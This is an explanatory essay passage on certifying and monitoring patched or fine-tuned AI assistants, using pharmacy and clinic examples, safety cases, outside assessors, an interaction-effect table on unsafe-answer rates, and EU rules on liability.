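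Monthly monitoring will catch only large changes. If an assistant's true rate of unsafe answers is 1%, the chance of seven or more unsafe answers in 200 requests is below 1%. At a true rate of 5%, the chance is about 88%, but at 2% it is only about 11%. To notice smaller changes, a customer needs to use more requests or combine several months of results.

An online clinic might use the same model version and harness, but with an assistant that can order repeat prescriptions and an adapter retrained last week to handle them. The certificate doesn't cover an ordering tool, and the retraining alone would have voided it. The patch may still be safe for the clinic, but the provider's results are little evidence either way. The clinic could test the patch on a copy of its assistant, with a dummy ordering service, and ask the provider to extend the certificate if the results are good.

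The pharmacy would be in the same position if it added an ordering tool next month. At the start of each session, its harness could compare the current configuration with the certified one and warn the owner of any mismatch. Otherwise, she might keep relying on a certificate that her staff had voided by changing the configuration.

### Safety cases and outside assessors

A provider could also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that the patched assistant won't give dangerous dosage advice. The provider then divides this into smaller claims that tests or other evidence can support, such as that customers' fine-tuning does not undo the patch, or that the assistant's summaries keep the rule about referring questions to a pharmacist.

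A safety case makes it easier than a certificate does to see which assumptions the conclusion depends on. It can also combine different kinds of evidence, such as test results and a permission limit. But a single false assumption can undermine the whole argument, and the writer may not think to question it. A provider that assumed its customers' fine-tunes behaved like its own model could support every other claim and still be wrong about the pharmacy.

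The provider and the customer could each write part of the case. The provider would argue that the patch works under stated conditions, and the pharmacy would show that its deployment meets them. If the pharmacy changed its adapter, it would have to revise only its own part. This division suits a fleet well, though small customers would need templates and automatic checks.

The evidence for the provider's part has to come from deployments similar to those the claim covers. OpenAI's 2026 forecasts of GPT-5.4's behavior could support a safety case for ordinary ChatGPT use, but they would lend little support to a claim about a pharmacy's fine-tune, because the main study left out developers' own products.

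An outside assessor could check such evidence and choose the sample of deployments. If the provider itself chose the 59 deployments in the sample certificate, it could pick those likely to pass, and the 5% bound would be invalid. The assessor would need the full list of covered deployments and would have to draw the sample from it at random.

Assessors also have to test the version that customers use. An assessor who tested only Anthropic's internal version of Claude Code could have missed the caching bug, as the company's own staff did. Anthropic's April 2026 account of the bug covers only its own products, so it provides no evidence about deployments that customers had fine-tuned.

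Even an assessor with full access to a provider's offices can't see the notes and documents that customers keep on their own servers. Customers would have to grant access separately or run the tests themselves and report the counts. Countries might not accept each other's assessors. At a UN meeting on vehicle rules, several delegations opposed automatic mutual recognition of process certificates, according to a record on GlobalAutoRegs.

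### Who answers for a failure?

Suppose the clinic's assistant gives dangerous advice after the clinic has changed its fine-tune and the provider has patched the model. Investigators can test the four possible combinations, and might find these rates of unsafe answers:

| | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1% |
| Clinic's fine-tune | 2% | 9% |

The fine-tune alone adds one percentage point, and the patch alone adds nothing. Together they add eight, so seven points come from their interaction. Because those seven points appear only when both changes are present, no further test can divide them between the clinic and the provider. They need a rule for such cases before anything goes wrong.

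One reasonable rule is that whoever could have found the problem before release should answer for it. If the certificate covered the clinic's configuration, the provider should answer for how the patch interacted with it. If the clinic had moved outside the certificate's limits and installed the patch without testing it, the clinic should answer for most of the harm, as long as the provider had published clear limits and kept the old version available. If the provider changed a filter or system prompt without warning and the clinic couldn't refuse the change, the provider should again be responsible.

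To apply this rule, investigators have to know which patch, adapter, prompt and notes were in use when the failure happened. If the provider deletes old model versions, or the customer doesn't log its changes, it could be impossible to fill in the table. The two sides could agree in the contract that missing records count against the side that lacks them.

EU law already divides some of the duties, making the supplier of a general-purpose model responsible for the model and the company that builds a system on it responsible for the system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If a customer changes the model enough to become a model provider itself, both companies may have duties for the model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The customer then has to document only its own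 modification.

The AI Act as adopted is stricter for high-risk systems. A business that turns a general chatbot into software for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if the change took very little computing power. The original provider must cooperate and supply information, unless it clearly ruled out such uses.

These rules determine who must document and assess a system, not who must compensate an injured patient. Compensation is covered by the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update under its control. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. If both are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount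 from either. The clinic and the provider would then have to divide the liability between themselves, and a court might have to decide how to treat the seven points that neither caused alone.
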